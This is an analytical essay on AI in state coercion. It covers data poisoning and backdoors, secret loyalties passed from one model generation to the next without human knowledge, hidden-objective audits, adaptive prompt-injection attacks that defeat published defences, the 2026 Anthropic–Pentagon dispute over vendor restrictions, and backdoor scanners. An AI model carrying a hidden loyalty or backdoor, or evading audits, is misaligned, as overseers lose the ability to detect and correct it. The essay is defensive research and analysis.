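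Several of the programs that study discussed have since closed, but the problem remains. In July 2020 California's attorney general cut off access to the records that the Los Angeles police had entered in a shared gang database, after the force's own audit found false entries. Leaving arrests out of the data doesn't fully solve the problem either. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated forecasts for Bogotá based only on crimes that victims reported. The forecasts still sent police to the wrong districts, because victims report crimes much less often in some districts than in others.

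### Secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne describe a model with a secret loyalty as one that works towards an attacker's goals across many different situations and plans for itself how to advance them. Unlike a backdoored model, it would need no trigger. At the checkpoint, a secretly loyal system that also wrote reports and proposed patrols might play down evidence against the attacker in all of these tasks, including in situations that the person who installed the loyalty had not foreseen.

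Forethought says government officials and foreign adversaries might install such a loyalty, but considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest danger. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that already do the company's engineering to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. No human employee would need to know. Because a whole workforce of AI systems may run on a few models, compromising those models would be enough to compromise the workforce.

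No published research has shown a secret loyalty of this kind. Forethought cites the "sleeper agents" experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) as a proof of concept, but that experiment showed a backdoor with a trigger, in which a model wrote insecure code when its instructions gave a particular year. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for someone else, but think this may change soon.

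Researchers have trained models to have simpler hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated grader used in its training and to hide this aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One exercise with four teams is weak evidence about success rates, but an agency that rents a closed commercial model has much the same access as the fourth team.

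*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) went further and built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. The models did not disclose the behaviour when asked. An automated investigator's success in finding it depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model to have and hide it. So a developer can already give a model a concealed preference for one side. These experiments didn't attempt to give a model the ability to pursue such a preference through long plans of its own.

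### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two lawsuits in 2026 concerned a supplier's power over a military system. Most of the public evidence about them is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers.

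The usage policy for Pentagon work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

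That autumn the Pentagon demanded a new term that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon replied that no supplier could have a veto over its operations.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. It refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, but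 required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

The government's technical case was a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also claimed that the company had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the designation, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

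Anthropic denied having any such access. It told the court that a delivered model does not change, and that the company can't alter it, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts. An update means training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. This evidence came from Anthropic, but the government offered nothing to rebut it and backed away from the claim of backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government still feared that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy views.

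That fear is technically sound, because any vendor could do this. A harmless incident from 2025 shows how a vendor's choices can affect a customer. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the issue. This risk is common to all vendors, so it doesn't by itself explain why the government singled out Anthropic. The government based that decision on a loss of trust in the company.

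Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law that Hegseth invoked concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of an adversary. She noted that, the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" about a contract. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

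The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed a second designation, made under a different law, and reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design a model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that this law does not require a bad motive. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

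The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law more narrowly, writing that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. This distinction helps decide who counts as a saboteur, because a supplier that announces what its product won't do gives the customer a chance to buy elsewhere.

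The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief for the government, replies that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. Anthropic, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, answers that the majority has turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. Both concerns are reasonable. A commander needs to know that a system will work when ordered to, and a supplier that risks being blacklisted for stating limits openly has a reason to keep quiet about them.

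Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse thought the court would probably agree (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, and Lin's ruling against the wider ban still stands. Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with a model.

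### From many soldiers to a few engineers

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines still depends on the people who train, update and run the machines. Both the ruler and an opponent can persuade, bribe or threaten these people. There are far fewer of them than there were soldiers, which may or may not help the opponent, depending on whether he needs them to help secretly or refuse openly.

For secret help, one person may be enough. Suppose ten engineers can each change the model alone, and an opponent has a 5 percent chance of winning over any one of them. The chance of winning over at least one is

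1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

If every change needs a second engineer's approval, the opponent has to win over two of the ten, and the chance of that is about 9 percent. If the security service also vets the ten so closely that each has only a 1 percent chance of being won over, the chance drops to about 0.4 percent. A state can vet ten people that closely, but not 100,000 soldiers.

Open refusal works only if enough people join. Suppose the ruler can keep the system running with any three of the ten engineers, so a walkout succeeds only if at least eight leave. If each has a 30 percent chance of joining, the chance of success is about 0.2 percent. Among a thousand soldiers with the same chance of refusing, about 300 would refuse, enough to disrupt many operations. These figures are for people who decide independently. Members of a small team who talk every day would be more likely to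 leave together or stay together, so the chance of a successful walkout would be higher than 0.2 percent.

A small staff therefore makes the check stronger for an opponent who can work in secret, if one person can act alone, and weaker for a movement that relies on public refusal. The secret opponent is more likely to be a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group than a crowd of protesters. Engineers also rarely face the people their system affects, so they feel less of the pressure that a riot policeman feels from his neighbours. But many work for private firms, some of them abroad, where a ruler can't easily punish them for leaving.

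The Anthropic dispute tested open refusal by a whole company, and refusing gave Anthropic little leverage. Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. But the demand for six more months of service shows that the Pentagon couldn't replace Claude immediately. Refusal would be more effective if it spread to the replacement suppliers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. Signing a brief is a much smaller step than refusing to work, so it is weak evidence that these employees would have refused.

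Even the ten engineers may not always be needed. If AI systems take over the training and updating of other AI systems, as in Forethought's scenario, a ruler or company head could dismiss most of the people who might have refused orders, taken a bribe or told a journalist.

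## How well do the defences work?

Agencies need separate defences for the data, the finished model, the live input and the person who acts on the output. For example, protecting a checkpoint system's training photographs does not stop a driver from fooling the system with a specially printed shirt. Researchers have measured the effectiveness of some of these defences much better than others.

### Records, signatures and filters

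*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, gives the most detailed official advice on training data. It recommends that dataset publishers attach a hash to each item. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. The guidance also recommends that anyone who revises the data sign each revision digitally, and that the database, where feasible, allow additions but no deletions. Before every training run, it says, engineers should check the database's certificate and stop if the check fails.

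These measures work well against tampering. If someone buys an expired web domain and serves different pictures from it, the new pictures do not match the recorded hashes, so the developer discards them. If a clerk removes the organiser's portrait from the watchlist, the records show who did it. But a hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the hash. The officials in Zhengzhou who turned depositors' health codes red had the access needed to assign colours, so a signed record would have identified them but not stopped them.

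Text collected from the open web has no trusted original to compare it with. The NSA and its partners suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many of them. The Pravda network already publishes on more than 190 sites, so its stories could pass that test more easily than a report in one local newspaper. The agencies call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data not to use it. An agency that buys a commercial language model is in effect already using such data. It can ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, but the certification wouldn't cover compromised material that nobody has detected.

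Filters that remove unusual records make poisoning harder. At the border agency, 25 false records with a score of 10 pushed the alarm threshold from 5 to 5.8. If a filter deletes every record labelled "harmless" that scores above 6, the attacker can use scores of 6 instead, but needs 67 false records to reach the same threshold. A clerk is more likely to notice 67 false records than 25. The filter also deletes genuine records of harmless travellers with high scores, which the program needs in order to learn where the boundary lies.

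Some of the guidance's advice is weaker than it looks. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison when few examples are poisoned. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text hardly diluted a backdoor with a rare trigger. The guidance also treats abrupt changes in a system's performance as likely signs of attack and gradual ones as likely natural. But a backdoor may not change measured performance until somebody uses the trigger, and a patient attacker can add poison slowly.

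### Letting fifty models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence against poisoning that has a mathematical guarantee. The method divides the training data into shares, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each record's contents determines its share, so inserting a record affects only one share.

Suppose there are 50 models, and 35 of them say "threat" while 15 say "no threat". Each model that an attacker corrupts can take one vote from the first group and add it to the second. After nine corrupted models the vote is still 26 to 24, and only the tenth produces a tie. In general, with n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, poisoning can't change the result if

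number of corrupted shares < (n₁ − n₂) / 2.

In the example, an attacker must corrupt at least ten of the 50 shares to reverse the result. Each inserted record can corrupt at most one share, so nine insertions cannot reverse it. Altering an existing record counts as a deletion and an insertion, which may affect two shares, so the guarantee covers only four alterations.

The guarantee holds whatever form the poisoned data takes. It also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. But the guaranteed answer can still be wrong. If 35 models are wrong for some other reason, the guarantee applies to their wrong answer.

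The method greatly reduces accuracy because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures that RAND also used, with 50,000 training pictures. The 50 models together classified 70 percent of test pictures correctly, while a single network of the same kind trained on all the data usually gets about 90 percent. For half of the test pictures, the answer was both correct and provably safe against nine insertions or deletions. Training all 50 models took about 75 minutes on one processor, and every new picture has to go through all of them. Dividing the data among 250 models lowered accuracy to 56 percent and reduced the guarantee for half of the pictures to five insertions or deletions.

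The method works much better if the pictures are trustworthy and an attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the pictures, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. The vote of a thousand models was correct for 89 percent of test pictures, and for half of the pictures, changing 392 labels could not have overturned the correct answer. If the method worked as well on an agency's photographs, the correct answers for at least half of them would be safe from the dishonest worker in the earlier example, who mislabelled 250.

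The voting method is hardly practical for large language models. To guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need more than 500 models that all agreed, each trained on a tiny fraction of the text. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by letting each record contribute to several models. A much bigger improvement may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true, voting methods already come within a constant factor of the best achievable protection, provided that the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

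### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

An agency that buys a finished model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, tested ways of doing this in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Testers trained clean and backdoored models, and competing teams wrote programs to tell them apart. The testers hid some of the models from the teams.

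Some programs looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which was fast but became less effective as models grew. Others used trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to find an input that forces a particular answer. The testers scored programs by AUC, the probability that a program rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the best trigger-inversion score was above 0.9 in 15 of 17 rounds. The lowest, 0.71, was for models that inspect network traffic, a security task.

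These figures overstate the method's performance because they cover only the 17 rounds, out of 26 in the programme, in which trigger inversion performed acceptably. AUC also doesn't measure how many clean models an agency would reject at its chosen detection threshold.

In the language-model round, four teams sorted the models perfectly. One team's program could find a backdoor's planted output without knowing the trigger. It tried every token in the vocabulary as a first word and looked for continuations to which the model assigned unusually high probability. This works because a model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger tends to complete that sentence once it has the first word, whatever came before. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted had no fixed sentence, so such a search might miss it.

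Weaker backdoors, which work less reliably, were sometimes harder to find. The testers ran the four programs with perfect scores on 12 language models with weaker backdoors. Results varied widely, and in the worst case a program did little better than guessing. In a round with question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. The poor results matter because an attacker who can use the trigger many times may not need a reliable backdoor.

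Programs that did well in one round of image models often did badly in another, although one team's entries improved in this respect over time. Adapting the programs to language models took substantial extra work. False alarms also persisted, partly because clean models can learn shortcuts that resemble backdoors, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts too, so flagging them is not entirely a mistake. The final report concludes that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. It also lists models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas the programme had not covered.

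Newer scanners have similar problems with unfamiliar triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work towards a scanner for models with public parameters. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner can't examine commercial models available only through an online service, and it doesn't repair the backdoors it finds, so the owner of a flagged model would usually have to discard it.

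The Microsoft scanner relies on a backdoored model having memorised its trigger and reproducing it when it writes freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter, defined by meaning instead of exact words. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have set it off.

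A harmless difference in training can also cause false alarms. One scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged two of six clean models because their developers had trained them with smaller adjustments at each step. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still found all 50 backdoored models in that test. Six clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a quarter of clean models would still pass all six about 18 percent of the time.

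Other programs check for a backdoor while the model is running. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a second, smaller model to predict what the main one will write next, and raises an alarm when the predictions are wrong unusually often. Most false alarms came from short replies. In the main experiments, the detector missed at most 0.3 percent of requests with a trigger, but the backdoors tested worked almost every time. It can also miss a backdoor that both models share, which is a risk for an agency that gets them from the same supplier. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect detection, even of a backdoor built to escape earlier methods. That result comes from the method's own developers, and nobody had yet designed a backdoor to escape this method.

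### Attacked images and second sensors

The standard defence for image models is adversarial training. Engineers compute attacks against the model while they train it, and teach it the correct answers for the attacked pictures. In the notation used earlier, they choose the parameters θ that

minimise the average of [ max J(θ, x + η, y) ], with no feature changed by more than ε.

The inner part is the attacker's problem, which the defender has to solve repeatedly as the model changes, so training takes several times as much computation as usual.

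RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such models with a standard set of strong attacks. By 2024 its best CIFAR-10 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, correctly classified about 94 percent of clean pictures and 74 percent of attacked ones, while ordinary models get almost none of the attacked pictures right. The team expected accuracy on attacked pictures to level off at around 90 percent, because some attacks change a picture so much that people misread it too.

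Even that figure applies only to small changes, up to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. A printed shirt can change pixels by more than that. In the clothing tests described earlier, one design rarely fooled an adversarially trained detector, but a later design, made with the defences in mind, usually did.

A second sensor can help if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a pattern hides its wearer from an ordinary camera 60 percent of the time and from a thermal camera 10 percent. If the failures are independent and either camera can raise the alarm, the wearer gets past both only 6 percent of the time. But this arrangement also adds the second camera's false alarms to the first's, and an attacker who wants to fake a threat has to fool only one of them. Requiring both cameras to agree makes it harder to fake a threat but easier to hide. The failures may also not be independent,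 because a wall, for example, hides a person from both cameras.

### Language models under adaptive attack

Developers often test prompt-injection defences against a fixed list of old attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and write new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks using adaptive attacks. They used automated searches that generated an attack, scored the result and revised it, and also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

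Most of the defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. When attacks were adapted to the defences, the rate rose above 90 percent for most of them. Defences that mark trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, had let through as few as 1 percent of the earlier attacks but let through more than 95 percent of the adapted ones. In one comparison, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those in which every attack on a fixed list had failed.

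Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget and tested each defence by itself. Their results show that the published claims were unreliable, but not how often a sentence planted in a captured ledger would work. The person who planted it would get no score to help them refine it. An agency might also combine several defences, although combining weak ones doesn't guarantee protection.

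Developers have since reported much lower success rates for attackers, as described earlier. But OpenAI's figure for Astra came from a fixed collection of attacks. If those attacks were developed on other models, the figure may understate how often an attacker who studies Astra itself would succeed. Nasr and colleagues criticise this reuse of known attacks.

Restricting a model's permissions can protect a system even when the model fails to recognise an attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes an assistant split into two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden actions, such as sending a file to a stranger. This assistant completed 77 percent of the tasks in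 a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected one.

Under this design, text in a document can't trigger an action that the rules forbid, but it can still corrupt what the second model writes, such as the summary of the ledger.

### The person at the screen

Human review catches some errors. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six London police trials of live face recognition and assessed 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible, lost four people in the crowd, and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 turned out to be the wrong person. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the officers caught slightly more than half of the 30 known errors. As far as is known, nobody was trying to deceive them.

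People also defer to a machine's suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Medical images differ from watchlist matches, but the guard at the checkpoint has a similar task, usually with less training and time.

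A reviewer who almost never sees a real threat is also more likely to miss one. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Airports try to counter this by adding artificial images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners see, and a police force could similarly put known cases among its alerts. It could also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output. That should make them defer to it less, but it takes up the time automation was meant to save.

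None of these remedies helps with a person the system fails to flag.

### What governments are testing

The 2025 data guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages military contractors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators to review it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* recommends that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body attack their models before using them in critical systems.

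The US military's research agency, DARPA, has funded both defences and attacks. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019, looked for defences that work against many kinds of attack. GARD helped fund Levine and Feizi's voting method and produced public software for testing defences.

DARPA's newer SABER programme tests complete military systems. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* says that researchers have tried poisoning and printed patches mostly in simulations or controlled physical settings. It calls the risks to battlefield systems "largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational conditions. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, says in a DARPA news item that no well-developed capability exists for assessing the systems that armed forces already use.

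DARPA's SABER programme is assembling a team to attack systems that combine sensors, using electronic, cyber and physical methods. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The attackers have to consider several sensors at once, and DARPA gives them varying amounts of information to find out how much inside knowledge matters. These tests could supply figures missing from research on combined sensors.

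### Repeated attempts

An attacker can choose when to try and may need only one success. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

Failed attempts also give the defender chances to notice the attack. Suppose the agency detects each failure with a probability of 10 percent and then shuts the attacker out for good. However long the attacker is willing to continue, the chance of ever succeeding is now

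0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17 percent.

Once the agency understands an attack, it can retrain the model and send the new version to every camera at once. In RAND's simulation with radar reflectors, retraining restored almost all of the precision the detector had lost. But engineers need time to check that the retraining hasn't caused other errors, and every camera has the same weakness until it receives the new version.

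Keeping the model and its scores secret makes each attack less likely to succeed, so the attacker has to make more attempts where the agency can see them. A state loses much of this advantage if it uses a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker with a copy can make the failed attempts in private.

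## Does deceiving a machine give the leverage that winning over a soldier gave?

Defences make attacks harder, but a patient opponent can still expect some to succeed. The value of a success depends on its leverage, meaning how much it changes what a ruler can do or is willing to do. When the police in Belgrade pretended not to hear the order to fire, Milošević could no longer clear the square, and he had reason to doubt that anyone would obey his next order. An organiser who gets past a checkpoint camera by wearing a shirt printed with a pattern that fools it has denied the ruler one arrest. The ruler may never learn of the evasion, in which case it cannot change what he is willing to do.

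### Six differences

| | Winning over a soldier | Deceiving a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Can be permanent, since a soldier who goes back risks punishment | Ends with the misleading input, though hidden tampering can last longer |
| Visibility | Other soldiers and the crowd often see it | Often nobody sees it |
| Public support | Makes it more likely | Makes little difference |
| Selectivity | The soldier chooses which orders to refuse | The trick usually works for anyone who has it |
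| Repair | The ruler can send another unit within hours, but it may refuse too | Engineers may need months to find the flaw, but one update can then fix every copy |
| Who can use it | Anyone who can appeal to soldiers, frighten them or pay them | Anyone with the skill, equipment or access |

A soldier's refusal becomes more useful when other soldiers hear of it, but publicity makes a trick against a machine less useful because the engineers will soon hear of it too. An opponent who fools a machine therefore has to choose between a lasting advantage kept secret and a public success that probably can't be repeated.

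The public success may still be worth having. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people obey because they believe the system sees everything, although it doesn't. Some lose their fear when they watch the system fail. But they learn only that they might get away with disobeying, whereas a policeman who lowers his shield shows them that some of the ruler's own men won't defend him.

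Public support can sway soldiers, but it doesn't affect a face-recognition model unless enough people coordinate their data or overwhelm the reviewers. A foreign intelligence service with no public support in a country can therefore deceive that country's machines, while a popular movement without engineers may be unable to.

Restoring trust in a system can take longer than updating it. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet. According to Small Wars Journal, this led to investigations, temporary reviews of Patriot deployments, and friction between the allies that took months to resolve. A ruler who no longer trusts his machines may likewise leave them switched off after engineers have fixed them.

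### A hundred soldiers and a hundred machines

A crowd faces 100 soldiers who have orders to clear a square. Each soldier refuses with probability 0.2, independently of the others. In another city, a crowd faces 100 identical machines with the same orders. Its engineers have an exploit, a way of using a flaw in the machines, that makes them stand still. It works with probability 0.2, and because the machines are identical, it works on all of them or on none. The expected number of failures is the same in both cities:

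100 × 0.2 = 20.

About 97 percent of the time, between 12 and 28 soldiers will refuse. All 100 machines will stop one time in five, and otherwise none will. Whether a crowd is better off facing soldiers or machines depends on how many failures it needs.

| Failures needed | Chance with soldiers | Chance with machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 20% |
| 20 | 54% | 20% |
| 30 | 1% | 20% |
| 50 | Less than one in a billion | 20% |

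Ten soldiers who step aside might open a gap wide enough for people to escape, and the crowd can be almost certain that ten will. If the crowd needs half the force to stand down, it has a chance only if the force is made up of machines.

But soldiers watch each other. Granovetter (1978) modelled how riots spread by giving each person a threshold, the share of the group he must see join before he joins too. In one example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 percent. The person at 0 starts, the person at 1 follows, and eventually everybody riots. If the 1 percent threshold is raised to 2 percent, only the first person riots.

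Refusals may spread in the same way. Suppose each soldier still has a 20 percent chance of refusing at first, but all the others will join once they see 20 refusals. The chance that the whole force refuses is then 54 percent. If the crowd's appeals raise each soldier's initial chance to 25 percent, the chance that the whole force refuses rises to about 90 percent. Improving an exploit by the same amount would raise the chance of stopping the machines only from 20 to 25 percent.

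So a small gain in persuasion can have a very large effect, depending on the soldiers' thresholds. If the others wait for 30 refusals before refusing themselves, the appeals raise the chance of a collapse only from about 1 percent to 15 percent.

Machines don't watch each other, but they share flaws and repairs. Small Wars Journal warns that a failure would recur in every node that runs the same AI model. A ruler can reduce this risk by buying from several suppliers, which Forethought recommends to governments as a protection against coups. Suppose five suppliers provide 20 machines each, and the crowd has a separate exploit for each make, again with a 20 percent chance of working. The chance that all 100 machines stop falls to

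0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent,

and the chance that at least 60 stop is about 6 percent. A varied force of machines thus behaves more like the independent soldiers, unless the five makes have a sensor or an underlying model in common.

### Does deception restore the lost check?

The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Loyalty shifts restrained rulers because a ruler could not be sure that his forces would carry out an order.
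2. Opponents can sometimes make machines fail to carry out an order.
3. A ruler who is unsure of his machines has to be as careful as one who is unsure of his soldiers.
4. So deception restores the check that automation removed.

Tests on cameras and language models support the second premise well, but no public evidence shows a crowd stopping a state's armed machines. The first premise is true but leaves out why soldiers disobey, which makes the third doubtful. A ruler who expects soldiers to refuse because the public hates a decree can withdraw the decree. If he expects an exploit instead, withdrawing the decree won't make his machines harder to fool, so he hires more engineers. Fooling a machine doesn't show whether people accept his rule, and it gives him less reason to change how he rules than a soldier's refusal would.

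Opponents might try to bargain by offering not to use an exploit, but to prove that they had one, they would probably have to reveal something that the engineers could study. A better reply is that deception can aid persuasion by protecting people while they gather support. An organiser who stays out of prison can help fill a square with protesters, and a full square is evidence of what the public thinks.

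A more dangerous problem is that a misled weapon may fire. A soldier who refuses to shoot leaves the people in front of him alive, but an exploit may have effects its users did not intend. Defense One (2015) notes that when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, operators were there to switch the system off. Without them, a malfunctioning or hacked weapon could keep attacking targets until it ran out of ammunition. Defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by Gizmodo, warns that large numbers of weapons of the same type could fail in this way at once. If one successful exploit in ten made the 100 machines fire instead of stopping, the crowd would have an 18 percent chance of safety and a 2 percent chance of a massacre that nobody had ordered.

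How much this matters depends on the machines' orders. The crowd has little to lose by trying the exploit if the ruler has already ordered the machines to fire, but it would be taking a terrible risk if he has only ordered them to block a road. The objection is weaker when the target is a camera that only records, although a false match can still send armed police to the wrong person.

Deceiving a machine also depends more on skill than on numbers. A movement that hopes for defections has reason to recruit widely, since each new member may have a relative in the security forces. An exploit might need only a dozen specialists, who may want something that most people don't. Disloyal soldiers have not always served the public either. According to the essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the Roman emperors' guards were auctioning off the empire by the second century.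 Specialists can share a method with thousands of people, but the police are then likely to learn it too.

Finally, a ruler whose machines fail can fall back on loyal men or cruder force, as Iran's ruler did in January 2026. He can also close every road or cut off the telephone network. Fooling a system that tells people apart does not protect anyone from weapons fired indiscriminately.

This objection contains the best argument for thinking that deception matters. A ruler who keeps men in reserve has to pay them, trust them and give them orders that they might refuse. He need not have suffered an attack to want that reserve, because it is enough that all his machines might fail together on the worst possible day. If he expects five crises, and in each one his opponents have a new 20 percent chance of stopping every machine, the chance of at least one total failure is

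1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

A cautious ruler would not dismiss his soldiers on those terms. The machines' unreliability may therefore keep him dependent on people even if nobody attacks the machines. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues to the US Congress that current AI is most dangerously fragile in the conditions that make autonomous weapons attractive, such as when communications are down. It asks for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. A dictator might keep humans involved out of self-interest. But he could keep a reserve much smaller than an army and fill it with men who have few ties to the public. He may also decide that machines that sometimes kill the wrong people are good enough.

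### The last mile

How many people a ruler will still need is in dispute. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. The "last mile" is a delivery term for the final stretch to the customer's door, which at the checkpoint corresponds to the guard's walk from his booth to the car.

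Some punishments don't need a guard to carry them out. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes future systems that would work like speed cameras for any rule the state chose, detecting littering or jaywalking and fining the offender at once. If the state controls the banks, it can collect the fine without sending anyone. Such fines would be a powerful way to discourage dissent, but they cannot clear protesters from a square or jail anyone.

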